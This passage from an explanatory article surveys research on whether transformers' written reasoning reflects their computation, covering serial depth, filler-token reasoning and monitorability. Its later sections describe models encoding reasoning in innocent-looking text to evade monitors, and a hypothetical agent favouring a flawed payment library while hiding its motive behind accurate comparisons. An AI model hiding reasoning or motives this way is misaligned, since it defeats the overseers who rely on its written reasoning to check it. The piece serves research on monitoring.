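| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
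| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The claim that a transformer can't follow the cups without intermediate text depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. The results about what transformers can do with more text assume a slight change to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a simpler rule. Without intermediate text, the number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can perform, and *T* intermediate tokens raise that limit to about *T*.

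These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so we can't use them to work out how many swaps a particular model can follow without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's depth, which is the longest chain of basic operations it can carry out between one interpretable piece of text and the next. Adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of ten, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The paper calculates that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 11,662. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

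Other designs can take many more serial steps without writing text. If a model with a depth of 11,662 fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times, the limit would rise to about 11.7 million. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a proof that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, can match in the same number of steps any deterministic computation done by chain of thought.

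The measure also depends on which data count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines many tokens at once, passes intermediate data from one round of refinement to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the calculated upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if people can't interpret these data, and 1.1 times if they can.

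### Text that does the work without describing it

When a problem does force a model to write, the text only has to carry information from one step to the next. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, and a model could use the names of 120 foods as a code for them. Its working would look like a shopping list, but the code would work as well as plain English for the computation. Sheffield and colleagues' measure reflects this limitation, since it counts text as a break in the hidden computation even if training has made the text unreadable. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training a model.

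Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on serial depth that a transformer can, in theory, hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor can detect it. They also cite experiments in which models that needed written reasoning to do a task struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor. So even if this kind of hiding is possible, current models may not learn it easily.

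Readable text can also leave out a bad motive. The theorems imply that long serial computations must appear in the text, but deciding to favour a payment library with a weakness may take so few serial steps that none of it has to appear. The agent that chose the library might therefore write long, accurate comparisons of speed and licences without revealing why it favoured that one.

A model doesn't need meaningful text for calculations it can do in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a special rule for addition. It failed on long lists if it had to answer immediately, but answered perfectly after a row of dots. The dots carry no information, but each gives the model another place to calculate. They add no serial depth, so a transformer with polynomially many dots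 still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The model learned to use the dots only when its training included examples that split the task into parallel parts.

Larger models can do this without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested the open model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when meaningless filler came between the question and the answer. Across four kinds of task and two models, the researchers recovered the intermediate values from the models' internal states 82–94% of the time. An auditor with access to those states may therefore be able to see reasoning that is missing from the text, although these tasks had simple steps that the researchers knew in advance.

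Text that looks meaningful can be just as unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers on solutions with reasoning steps that a program could check. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that further training that rewards only the final answer is unlikely to fix this. Legibility training rewards solutions that are easy to check, but the model may have found its answer another way.

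The newest models' written reasoning is useful evidence of how they reached an answer, but not a dependable record. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'.
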